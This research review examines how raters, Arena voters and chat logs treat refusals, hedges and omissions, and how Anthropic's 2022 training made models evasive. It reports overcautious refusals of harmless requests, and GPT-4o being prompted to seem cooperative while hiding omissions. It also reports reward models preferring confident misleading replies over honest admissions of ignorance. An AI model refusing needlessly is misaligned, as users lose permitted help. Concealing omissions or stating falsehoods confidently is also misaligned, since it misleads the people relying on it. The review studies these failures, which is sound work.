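Knowledge and time help raters catch different errors. The scientists noticed that an answer had missed the main point because they knew the paper, and an outsider couldn't have noticed this just by rereading the answer. Knowing the paper was little help in spotting a false page number, but anyone with time could have looked it up. The crowdworkers in the assertiveness experiment didn't necessarily know the subject, and three minutes left them little time to check.

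Giving raters more time helps only up to a point. *DeepFact* (2026) describes experts checking the claims in long AI-written research reports. They concentrated well on the first several claims, then got worse as they went on. Adding a second expert helped less than one might expect, because second experts from a slightly different field often deferred to the first. When two raters agree, only one of them may have really checked the claim.

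Raters reliably catch only one of the four kinds of error, the open refusal, and they penalize it heavily when the request was reasonable. They would probably catch insults too, but modern chatbots produce so few that these experiments barely tested this. Non-expert raters in a hurry miss most false claims, especially in confident answers. Experts do better on subjects they understand, but need a reason to check claims about other subjects.

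There is less evidence on missing facts, and the results depend most on the rater. People who know what an answer should contain, or have the source to hand, notice large gaps and may be as good at finding omissions as errors. No study has tested lay raters as directly, but the bicycle experiment suggests that they would do badly unless the other answer included the missing fact.

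## Experiments on how people rate refusals and hedged answers

Raters notice open refusals and mark them down, but how much they deduct depends on the wording. Several experiments have varied the wording of refusals, and others the wording of hedges. In most, participants played the part of the person asking.

### Five ways to respond to a doubtful request

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States ask chatbots questions that looked harmless. Each question came with a motive for the participant to imagine. Someone asking how vaccines work, for example, might imagine being a medical student with an assignment or a speechwriter planning to claim falsely that vaccines don't work. Each participant asked eight questions, four with a harmless motive and four with a malicious one, and rated each response immediately on ten seven-point scales.

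The chatbot responded in one of five ways, which GPT-4o had written in advance. Adding up the paper's published coefficients gives these average scores out of seven:

| Response | Helpful | Satisfying | Ethically appropriate | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance: a complete, specific answer | 5.4 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance: general information, with the specifics left out | 4.0 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
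| Redirection: declines, but offers related information | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Explained refusal: declines and gives a reason | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal: "I can't answer that" | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.2 |

Direct refusals did worst on every scale in the table. Partial compliance did best of the four cautious responses, with a penalty less than half that of a direct refusal. An explanation made a refusal seem more ethical and transparent, but did little to make it seem helpful.

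In two earlier experiments, reported in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of denial, first for requests beyond the system's abilities and then for requests against its rules. Participants found a brief denial with no reason the most frustrating and the least useful, and generally liked denials that redirected them to something else. Redirection did much worse in Zheng and colleagues' results, probably because they also compared it with a full answer, which people may prefer to any kind of refusal.

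### How much the user's intent mattered

Zheng and colleagues report that people's ethical judgements depended far more on the chatbot's response strategy than on the user's intent. Strategy was associated with about 22% of the variation in the ratings (η² = 0.219), and intent with 0.04% (η² = 0.0004). Eta squared (η²) is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that is associated with one factor. For strategy, it would be 1 if all direct refusals scored 2 and all full answers scored 6, and 0 if the groups had the same average.

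The second figure, for intent alone, understates how much people cared about intent. It measures whether they gave higher or lower scores to responses to malicious requests, whatever the response was. A person who cares about intent should mark down a full answer to a malicious request and mark up a refusal, and these two reactions cancel out in an average. The published coefficients imply that a malicious motive lowered the ethical score of a full answer by about 0.3 points and raised the scores of the four cautious responses by about 0.45 on average. Zheng and colleagues treated this pattern as a separate factor, the match between motive and response. Its η² was 0.013, which is more than thirty times the figure for intent alone but only about a seventeenth of the figure for strategy.

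Even so, participants who imagined a malicious motive rated a full answer about 5.8 out of 7 for ethical appropriateness, and a direct refusal only about 4.1. The choice of questions and answers helps to explain this. The questions included the benefits of a balanced diet and examples of comic satire, and the researchers screened every response to make sure it contained nothing harmful. A speechwriter who wants to lie about vaccines gains little from an accurate account of how they work. The result therefore doesn't show that people would approve of giving harmful information to someone with a malicious motive, such as telling a poisoner how much paracetamol to use.

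The paper also concludes that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones. But its figures for direct refusals show the opposite, with average satisfaction of about 2.4 for people with a malicious motive and 1.7 for people with a harmless one. The paper bases its conclusion on separate coefficients for motive, strategy and the match between them. In this design, motive and strategy fully determine the match, so those coefficients can't be interpreted separately.

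### Why partial compliance did well

Under the simple model above, raters who overlook omissions should favour an answer that seems complete over one that openly declines. The partial-compliance responses in this experiment are close to a direct test of that, because the researchers instructed GPT-4o to make them appear cooperative but stay vague, and not to mention that anything was missing. This seems to have worked, as participants scored them only 1.3 points below full answers for how far the chatbot had complied, compared with 4.2 points below for direct refusals.

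Participants never saw a full answer to the same question alongside the partial one. They may have missed the omission, or they may have noticed it and found the general information good enough. The better explanation probably varies with the question. A general answer about balanced diets may be all that anyone needs, but an answer about the maximum dose of paracetamol is nearly useless if it doesn't give the dose. It would help to separate the two explanations if participants saw the full answer afterwards and rated the partial one again.

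Chatbots seldom used partial compliance, the cautious response that people minded least. Zheng and colleagues put their questions, and 440 others that sounded openly harmful, to nine language models from the GPT-4o generation. The models used partial compliance less often than the other cautious strategies, and least often when told that the user had a malicious motive. A newer study, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and classed only 4% of responses to harmful prompts as partial compliance and 17% as full compliance. However, it defined partial compliance differently. A response had to deliver a recognisable part of what the user requested, so safe general information on the same subject might not count.

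Reward models may be one reason. Zheng and colleagues had five public reward models and GPT-4o, acting as an AI judge, score all five strategies. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the cautious strategies, and several of the scorers rated direct refusal highest when the motive was malicious. For most of the reward models, scores depended on intent much more than the participants' ratings did, although two gave higher scores to full answers even when requests were openly harmful. A system trained on the stricter models would learn to refuse openly when its users would have preferred a vague answer. That caution would come from the reward model rather than from ordinary users' preferences, though it could still come from raters if the people or AI judges behind the training data had been told to put safety first.

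### A false answer or no answer

A system may also decline because it doesn't know the answer, and then the alternative may be a false answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people in the United States each rated 18 responses to questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true and a false answer to each question, and participants saw either one of these or a refusal. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals, and half of the remaining answers were false.

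On a five-point scale, participants were about 0.75 points more satisfied with true answers than with false ones. Their satisfaction with refusals was nearly two points below the average for true and false answers combined. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2, close to the minimum. Participants also rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones, so as a group they could partly tell them apart, but they were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.

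This doesn't mean that anyone knowingly preferred a falsehood. The average for false answers mixes people who spotted the error with people who believed it, and the believers would have been as satisfied as if the answer had been true. Believing it also did them no harm, since they hadn't asked the question and weren't going to act on the reply, so H in the simple model was close to zero for them. It would be higher for a person about to swallow eight tablets.

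Explaining a refusal helped, but only when refusals were rare. Among people who saw two refusals, satisfaction with the refusals rose from 1.2 to 1.9 when the system said it had found too little information or conflicting information. Among those who saw four, the score rose only to 1.4, a difference that could be due to chance. People may start to hear a repeated explanation as an excuse. Even with two explained refusals, average satisfaction over all 18 responses was slightly lower than with none (3.21 against 3.38).

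When a system sometimes admitted ignorance, participants rated its other answers no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. They were right, because the refusals in this experiment replaced true answers as often as false ones, and half of the remaining answers were still false. A system that declined only when it was likely to be wrong might earn more trust over time, but Nahar and colleagues didn't test one.

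These results contradict the claim that raters reward answers for looking safe, at least when the rater is in the user's position and the cautious answer is a refusal. People disliked a refusal even when the motive was malicious and even when the alternative was false. They judged a vague answer much less harshly if it didn't admit to holding anything back, so the claim may still be true of undisclosed omissions. Recorded votes from real conversations are a better test of what users do when they want the answer for themselves.

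### What raters do with hedges

A hedged answer still gives the user some information, so raters should penalize it less than a refusal. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for expressions of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure" in four public sets of preference comparisons that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the answers that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected answer, so raters chose about 47% of the answers that contained a hedge.

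That is a small bias, and raters showed no matching preference for confident phrases. Expressions such as "I'm 100% certain" also appeared slightly more often in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Raters preferred plain statements to both. This is consistent with Hosking and colleagues' finding that assertive answers got higher scores, because an answer such as "The capital is Nouakchott" is assertive without a phrase expressing certainty.

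Raters may also have rejected hedged answers because they were less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to answer multiple-choice questions and express their confidence, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the confident ones. If hedged answers in the preference data were also wrong more often, a rater who cared only about accuracy would have rejected more of them. One of the four datasets was also synthetic, so some of the choices may not reflect human preferences.

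Zhou and colleagues removed differences in content by giving the reward model the question "What is the capital of X?" followed only by an opening phrase, such as "I think it's". Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged phrases implies that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time, a far stronger preference than the data contained. The reward model may have exaggerated the raters' bias, or it may have scored these fragments oddly because they were unlike real answers.

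Even this small bias could matter after training. In the earlier illustration, with β = 0.1 and a style that starts out in 20% of answers, a win rate of 47% would cut that style's share to about 7%, assuming that the hedge itself caused the losses. Zhou and colleagues found that the base models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more hedges than confident phrases, while the versions trained with RLHF used more confident phrases than hedges. More recent systems still seem to avoid hedging. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues, which found that models tend to favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

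### What users do with hedges

People act on hedges, so raters' dislike of them can do harm. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game in which an AI agent offered the capitals of obscure countries. For each question, the players saw only the opening of the agent's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the capital up later. They relied on the agent about 90% of the time, whether it sounded certain or made a plain statement. When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

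In a second version, players saw the whole answer, learned after each round whether they had decided well, and won or lost a point for relying on Marvin. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. When it hedged on exactly those answers, players made the right decision 97% of the time over 50 rounds. For a second group, Marvin gave five wrong answers in a confident tone during the first 20 rounds. These players made the right decision in 76% of the early rounds and 86% of the later ones, even though Marvin was by then hedging on exactly its wrong answers. For a third group, Marvin instead hedged on five correct answers in the early rounds. These players did worse at first (66%) but recovered to 98%. Confident wrong answers therefore harmed players' decisions for longer than hedged correct ones, though each group had only 25 people.

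*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) also shows that the effect of hedges depends heavily on where they are placed. In its experiment, people worked with an AI over many turns. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, people accepted 34% of its errors instead of 59%. They accepted its correct turns almost as often (74% against 79%, a difference that chance could explain). When the researchers instead placed hedges using the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct turns, and none of the effects was statistically significant. People still accepted the flagged errors less often, by about 16 percentage points, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real benefit.

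Raters who mark down a hedge may therefore be penalising the words that would have made a user check the answer. This is a different problem from excessive caution. In the paracetamol example, it could teach a system to state a doubtful dose without a hedge. But a system that can't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones will hedge both, and people can reasonably find those hedges unhelpful.

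### Users, reviewers and people who answer for mistakes

A safety reviewer judges an answer by different criteria from the person who asked for it, so the same refusal could seem correct to the reviewer and useless to the asker. A reviewer who might lose work over a bad decision has a further reason to be careful.

For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is well organised and complete, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. Dai and colleagues expect the first to rank higher for helpfulness and the second for harmlessness. Raters agreed with each other 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about harmlessness, but only 62% when they gave one overall verdict. This modest drop suggests that some raters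 weighed the two aims differently when they had no instructions on how to do so.

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, later published a large set of comparisons labelled with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness and with a single overall preference. A researcher could take every pair in which the more harmless answer was ranked less helpful and count how often each answer won overall. The count would show how one team of annotators settled the conflict under one set of guidelines, but not what the same people would have chosen as users.

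Taking part in a conversation can also change how someone judges it. *Online vs Offline* (2024) cites research by Komatani and colleagues, who found that people who had talked with a dialogue system perceived the conversation quite differently from outsiders who annotated it. That research didn't examine caution, so it doesn't show which group would have judged a refusal more harshly.

No experiment appears to have tested whether people rate caution in the same AI answers differently when they have different roles or are held accountable for their mistakes. This comparison is central to the whole question because the people in the experiments above judged as users and disliked refusals, while the people whose ratings train AI systems may have safety guidelines to follow and a supervisor who checks their work.

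Researchers could easily run such an experiment by writing several answers to the paracetamol question: one complete, one without the warning about cold remedies, one vague and one that refuses. They could ask some participants to choose as the person with the cold and others as safety reviewers, and tell half of each group that a pharmacist would check their choices. The pharmacist's instructions would matter as much as the checking. If participants were held accountable only for approving something dangerous, the refusal would be their safest choice, much as driving past was for the Los Angeles police. If they were also held accountable for passing over the answer that would have prevented an overdose, choosing the refusal would also be risky.

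## What recorded votes and chat logs show

Without such an experiment, researchers have to compare users and reviewers using the records both groups have left. Companies and researchers have published hundreds of thousands of preference comparisons, some made by paid annotators following instructions and some by website visitors who wanted an answer for themselves. Ordinary chat logs also show whether people carried on after a refusal. Most of these records include a choice but not the reason for it, so researchers have to infer from many choices what people were reacting to.

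### How votes become readable features

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this without deciding in advance what to look for. They applied it to seven public datasets in three steps.

First, they turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract answer B's list from answer A's. The result captures how the two answers differ, but no person can read it. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds each list of differences from a few components called features. For each dataset, the network has 32 features and can use only about four per pair. This pushes each feature towards a single recurring difference, such as one answer refusing while the other complies. A feature's value is positive if A shows more of it, negative if B does, and zero if the two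 answers don't differ in that respect.

Next, a language model reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes what they have in common, for example "refuses user's request". A second model gets only the description and marks which answer in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep the description if these marks correlate with the feature's actual values.

The last step is to estimate how each feature affects the vote, using a formula much like Bradley and Terry's:

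P(A wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count between the two answers. A program fits α, β and γ to the recorded votes. Because length has its own term, β reflects what the feature adds among pairs with the same difference in length. Refusals are usually short, so without the length term, their β would also reflect the votes they lose for being brief.

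Movva and colleagues express each effect as answer A's predicted win rate when A has the feature minus its predicted win rate when B has it. An effect of −31 points therefore means that the answer with the feature wins about 35% of the time and its rival about 65%, not that the feature lowers an answer's win rate from 50% to 19%.

The features predict votes well in some datasets and poorly in others. On votes from the website Chatbot Arena, they achieved 93% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early "helpful and harmless" data, they achieved only 30%, so they don't explain most of what those annotators responded to.

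The method also can't detect a missing fact. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, which could well have included one about the maximum dose of paracetamol. Even if that question had stayed in, the method only finds features that recur across many pairs of answers, and "doesn't mention cold remedies" would never recur often enough. Their results are about refusals, hedges and vagueness, which look similar whatever the question.

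### Opposite verdicts on caution

Four of the seven datasets are most relevant to caution. For HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the developers asked annotators to consider harm as well as helpfulness. In PRISM, researchers encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion with a range of chatbots. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, lets visitors type any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote.

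| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Informs at some length instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
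| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definite answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |

Arena voters penalized refusals about as heavily as the PKU annotators penalized compliance with harmful requests. But the PKU annotators also preferred a definite answer to a hedge or refusal, so they didn't favor caution in general.

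The HH-RLHF annotators penalized deflecting questions and engaging with criminal requests equally. These judgments are consistent, because most questions call for a direct answer but a request for help with a robbery doesn't. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found a related pattern when they trained models to predict the same annotators' choices. Using only the text, their best model ordered 72% of pairs correctly. Labeling the refusals raised this to 74%, while providing a toxicity score for each answer raised it to 78%. A label that groups all refusals together should help very little if annotators reward some and punish others. But the small gain isn't strong evidence of this by itself, because the text already contained the refusals.

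PRISM's participants favoured a neutral tone (+9 points) and disliked both firm opinions and refusals to give an opinion. Participants saw up to four answers at once. The 44-point effect is probably inflated because Movva and colleagues compared only the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated, which leaves out pairs with closer ratings.

Each dataset has its own set of features, so two rows of the table may not measure quite the same thing. Movva and colleagues therefore had an AI judge look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Preferences still differed, and some reversed. For instance, flippant jokes helped an answer on Arena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

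### Fifty thousand Arena votes

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied refusals on Chatbot Arena more directly, using 49,938 votes on single-prompt conversations. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, then trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier was right 88% of the time on answers it hadn't seen. It separated refusals on ethical grounds from refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live prices. It also identified disclaimers, which state a reservation but still attempt the task.

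| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ties lower all the win rates. Without them, a normal answer won about 52% of its votes and an ethical refusal about 14%. The refusal win rate is still far below the roughly 35% implied by Movva and colleagues' estimate. Their refusal feature was active in 16% of pairs, while an AI judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%, so the feature probably also picks up milder cases. Their estimate also excludes the part of the penalty that comes from refusals being short.

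A model that refuses often may also be worse in other ways. Pasch therefore controlled for which two models were competing, how long the answers were and how closely they matched the prompt. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21, while disclaimers lowered it by 7 to 10. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people likewise minded a partial answer much less than a refusal.

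Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because people feel judged by them. Another possible reason is that technical refusals are more often right. A chatbot without live data that quotes today's gold price is making it up, and a voter who realises this may prefer the chatbot that admits it doesn't know.

Many of the ethical refusals seem to have been unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for categories such as violence and hate, flagged only 30% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. The other 70% included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of votes on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. On prompts flagged as seeking help with illegal activity, they won 15%, lost 34% and tied 51%. Many of those ties may be cases where both models refused.

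Votes against refusals to write a joke are probably fair, because the user lost something and nobody gained. This reasoning doesn't apply to votes against refusals to help with a crime, because the potential victims had no say, as in Prendergast's model. But the moderation tool can't show how many flagged requests would have led to harm.

Ethical refusals one standard deviation longer than average also won about 9 percentage points more often. Longer refusals tend to contain a reason or an alternative, but Pasch measured only their length.

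### Reversing the votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues consider many Arena votes against refusals unsafe, and tested the effect of reversing them. They took the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and recorded the refusal as the winner. Then they trained a small reward model on the altered data and another on the original votes.

On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Scores on the other subjects, which include mathematics and following instructions, didn't change measurably. Random guessing would score 25% on the safety questions, so the reward model trained on the original votes had learned to prefer the unsafe answers.

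Reversing the votes makes sense only if the refusals were correct. Movva and colleagues say they were, but one of their examples is a request for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers. One model wrote the interview, and the other declined because of the "implied harmful acts". Many readers would call the interview black comedy and agree with the voter who preferred it. Relabelling by this rule could therefore teach a reward model to favour some needless refusals.

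Votes on refusals also affect Arena's public rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the rankings with the reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A company that wants to rank highly on Arena therefore has a reason to make its models refuse less. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) estimated from Arena votes that strict refusal policies at the leading companies let weaker open models compete for market share among users who make risky requests.

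### What people do after a refusal

Chat logs record people's behaviour rather than their opinions. They show how often people send another message after a refusal and after an answer, but a difference between the two rates may not be caused by the refusal. Chatbots mostly refuse risky requests, and people who make those requests may be less likely to continue whatever the reply.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, got around this by using the randomness in chatbots' replies. The same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in the next. In one log, ten conversations began with the same request for an episode of a series based on the Disney film *Encanto*, in which the heroine uses infernal powers to hypnotise her cousin. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. When chance determines which users are refused, any later difference in their behaviour is probably due to the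 refusal.

Few prompts recur word for word, so Kireyev also compared prompts with similar meanings and similar risk scores from OpenAI's moderation tool. One set of models predicted how likely each prompt was to be refused, and another predicted how likely the user was to send a second message after a refusal or an answer. The final estimate combines these predictions with what users actually did, giving more weight to answered prompts that closely resemble the refused ones.

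The data came from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and covered 15 models. Some models appeared in more than one pool of conversations, so there were 19 cases in total. Thirteen had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. In seven of those, a refusal reduced the share of people who sent another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

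"No clear effect" covers very different results. For GPT-4.1 mini, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.3, so refusals made almost no difference to whether people continued. For GPT-4o mini on a pool of riskier prompts, it runs from a loss of 11.5 points to a gain of 1.8, so refusals could have substantially reduced how many people continued.

Adjusting for prompts greatly changed some results. Users of Koala, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to about 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts. Without this adjustment, refusals can appear to cause departures that would have happened anyway.

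Kireyev's approach is valid only if the refused and answered conversations don't differ in some other hidden way. In six of the 13 cases, under at least one way of matching prompts, such a difference could overturn the result only if it more than tripled the odds of a refusal. The other results are more fragile. The method also works badly for the most cautious models. Llama 2 13B, for example, refused 68% of risky prompts, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate.

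The penalty for a refusal also depended on who was using the model. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 among people making riskier requests. Wording may matter as well. For one version of GPT-4 Turbo, the penalty was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones, which fits Pasch's finding about length.

These figures measure whether people continue a conversation, not the quality of the answers. Someone who asks for the daily limit for paracetamol may leave satisfied with a correct answer or with a false one they believe. A person who wanted to poison a housemate and gives up after a refusal counts as a loss, though the developer wanted that outcome.

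Staying in a conversation can be equally misleading, because people may keep going when they haven't got what they wanted. In a pool of risky conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, people seemed 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a decrease. Kireyev found that 41% of their follow-ups were empty, which made the chatbot produce a new reply, often with the content it had just refused. Of the follow-ups that contained text, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request.

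### Why the datasets disagree

The annotators in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had more reason to consider harm than Arena voters did. HH-RLHF combines comparisons that Anthropic collected, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, which probably explains why answers that deflect and answers that engage with crime both do worse in it. An Arena voter sees two answers to a prompt they wrote and picks the one they prefer.

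The prompts differ as well. Raters who prefer refusals to violent requests will look cautious in a dataset full of such requests, even if they like direct answers to everything else, and their preference can't appear in a dataset that has none. PRISM's participants talked about religion and abortion, where a balanced answer is usually available. Some Arena users wanted erotic stories, and an answer that avoided sexual content lost 14 points. That penalty didn't change when Movva and colleagues removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so voters seem to have wanted the content itself and not just disliked the refusals.

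How many votes an answer wins also depends on what it competes against. In Pasch's data, ethical disclaimers won 38% of votes overall, slightly more than normal answers did, but only 27% when paired with a normal answer. Their overall share was higher partly because they often competed with refusals. The way researchers generate answers can similarly affect a whole dataset. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, some of which engaged with a topic while others declined. Another dataset, Community Alignment, gave annotators much the same instructions but had one model write four answers expressing different values. Those answers differed in their advice but seldom in whether they gave any, so the data contain little information about refusals.

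Preferences also depend on who is rating. Community Alignment's annotators preferred advice that favoured traditional, cautious choices and respect for authority (+17 points), but the strength of this preference varied by country. Arena votes can't be broken down in a similar way. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a release of about 136,000 votes from 2025 that has no demographic information, because people vote anonymously. Replacing people with AI judges would also change the results, since Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, found that AI judges favour refusals of sensitive requests more than people do.

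These datasets differ in all four respects at once, so nobody can say how much of the gap between Arena and PKU-SafeRLHF comes from the instructions and how much from the people.

The votes also show only correlations, as Movva and colleagues stress. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points. The examples suggest that the penalty arose because sustainability had nothing to do with the question. One person, for instance, had asked how to build a website and got advice about green web hosting. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely reason, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A penalty for hedging could likewise be a penalty for errors, since Zhou and colleagues found that hedged answers were more often wrong.

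### Ratings that change from one day to the next

Raters may not have the stable preferences that the analysis has assumed so far. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in PRISM where one person had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once, on a scale of about 100 points. In 20% of these cases, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One participant gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

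Another participant scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues think the reply may have seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. If so, the same person can reward an answer's caution one time and punish it the next, depending on what they have in mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Some people gave inconsistent ratings to similar prompts. One gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems and 0 to a differently worded version. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, whereas random changes of mind would favour neither caution nor boldness. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the inconsistent annotators changed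 the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

A developer who filters out unreliable raters could therefore unintentionally make a system more cautious. However, the 18.6% applies to judgements of requests, not choices between answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also didn't test whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

Consistent raters can also be inaccurate. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 can't be very inconsistent, even if many of those prompts are harmless. This may explain part of the 13-point difference. A filter for consistency would keep that person's ratings and discard those of someone who tried to make finer distinctions and sometimes wavered.

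## What happened when models were trained on the ratings

Inconsistent or biased ratings affect users only once a developer trains a model on them. Developers seldom publish both what they told raters to reward and how the trained model behaved. Anthropic and OpenAI published some of the fullest accounts in 2022. Both companies have since replaced those models, but the accounts show how training on raters' choices between two replies can make a model routinely evade questions or hedge its answers.

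### Anthropic's evasive assistant

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a language model and, at each turn, choose one of two replies to continue the conversation. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the red-teaming data, they tried to provoke the model into doing something bad, such as planning a bank robbery, and chose the more *harmful* reply. Training then treated the other reply as the better one. The base dataset held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming ones. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

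Many of the project's early models gave the same exaggerated replies to every remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had put too much emphasis on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A model can probably score well on a red-teaming prompt just by recognising that the request is sensitive and replying "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than giving good help.

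Anthropic published two explanations for this. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) states that "evasiveness was rewarded as a response to harmful inputs by our crowdworkers". The April paper had put more weight on the design of the task. Because workers kept choosing the worse reply, the data taught models what not to do but not what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. The researchers had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it.

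The two explanations are compatible. For any single pair of replies, asking which is more harmful and asking which is less harmful should produce the same winner. The difference lies in what happens next. The chosen reply carried the conversation forward, so red-teaming chats tended to go from bad to worse, and after the first turn they offered few examples of a thoughtful reply. (The December paper is itself unclear about the instruction. Its main text recalls asking workers for the more harmless reply, and a footnote recalls asking for the more harmful one.)

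Neither wording included usefulness as a criterion. "I can't answer that" is harmless, so a worker who chose it was following the instructions. In the simple model, the red-teaming task set d, the chance that a rater counts what a cautious answer lacks, close to zero. The Anthropic case is therefore good evidence that ratings can make a system evasive, but weak evidence that the workers themselves liked evasion. When workers in the same project were asked to choose the more helpful reply, they had much less reason to choose a deflection. This fits the later finding that deflecting reduced the votes an answer received in the combined HH-RLHF data.

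Training also did little to restrain the pull towards caution. The April paper reports a KL penalty of 0.001, much weaker than the β = 0.1 in the earlier illustration, which used the same reward scale. With a penalty that weak, even a tiny consistent preference for caution would in theory produce a system that was always cautious. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty had very little influence and might be unnecessary. In practice, their runs stopped long before that point, and the over-cautious models came from an earlier stage that may have used different settings.

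The researchers partly remedied this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, without changing the ratings. They found that adjusting the share could produce a model that avoided sensitive topics almost entirely or one that almost always engaged with them. The developer's choice of prompt mix therefore influenced the assistant's caution at least as much as any individual rater's taste did.

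### A polished answer beats "I don't know"

The same project also produced the opposite fault. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs of replies that Anthropic researchers had written, where the better reply was known. The largest model chose the better reply 86% of the time, but it was confidently wrong about three pairs. In all three, it preferred a thorough, well-written but misleading reply to one that admitted ignorance.

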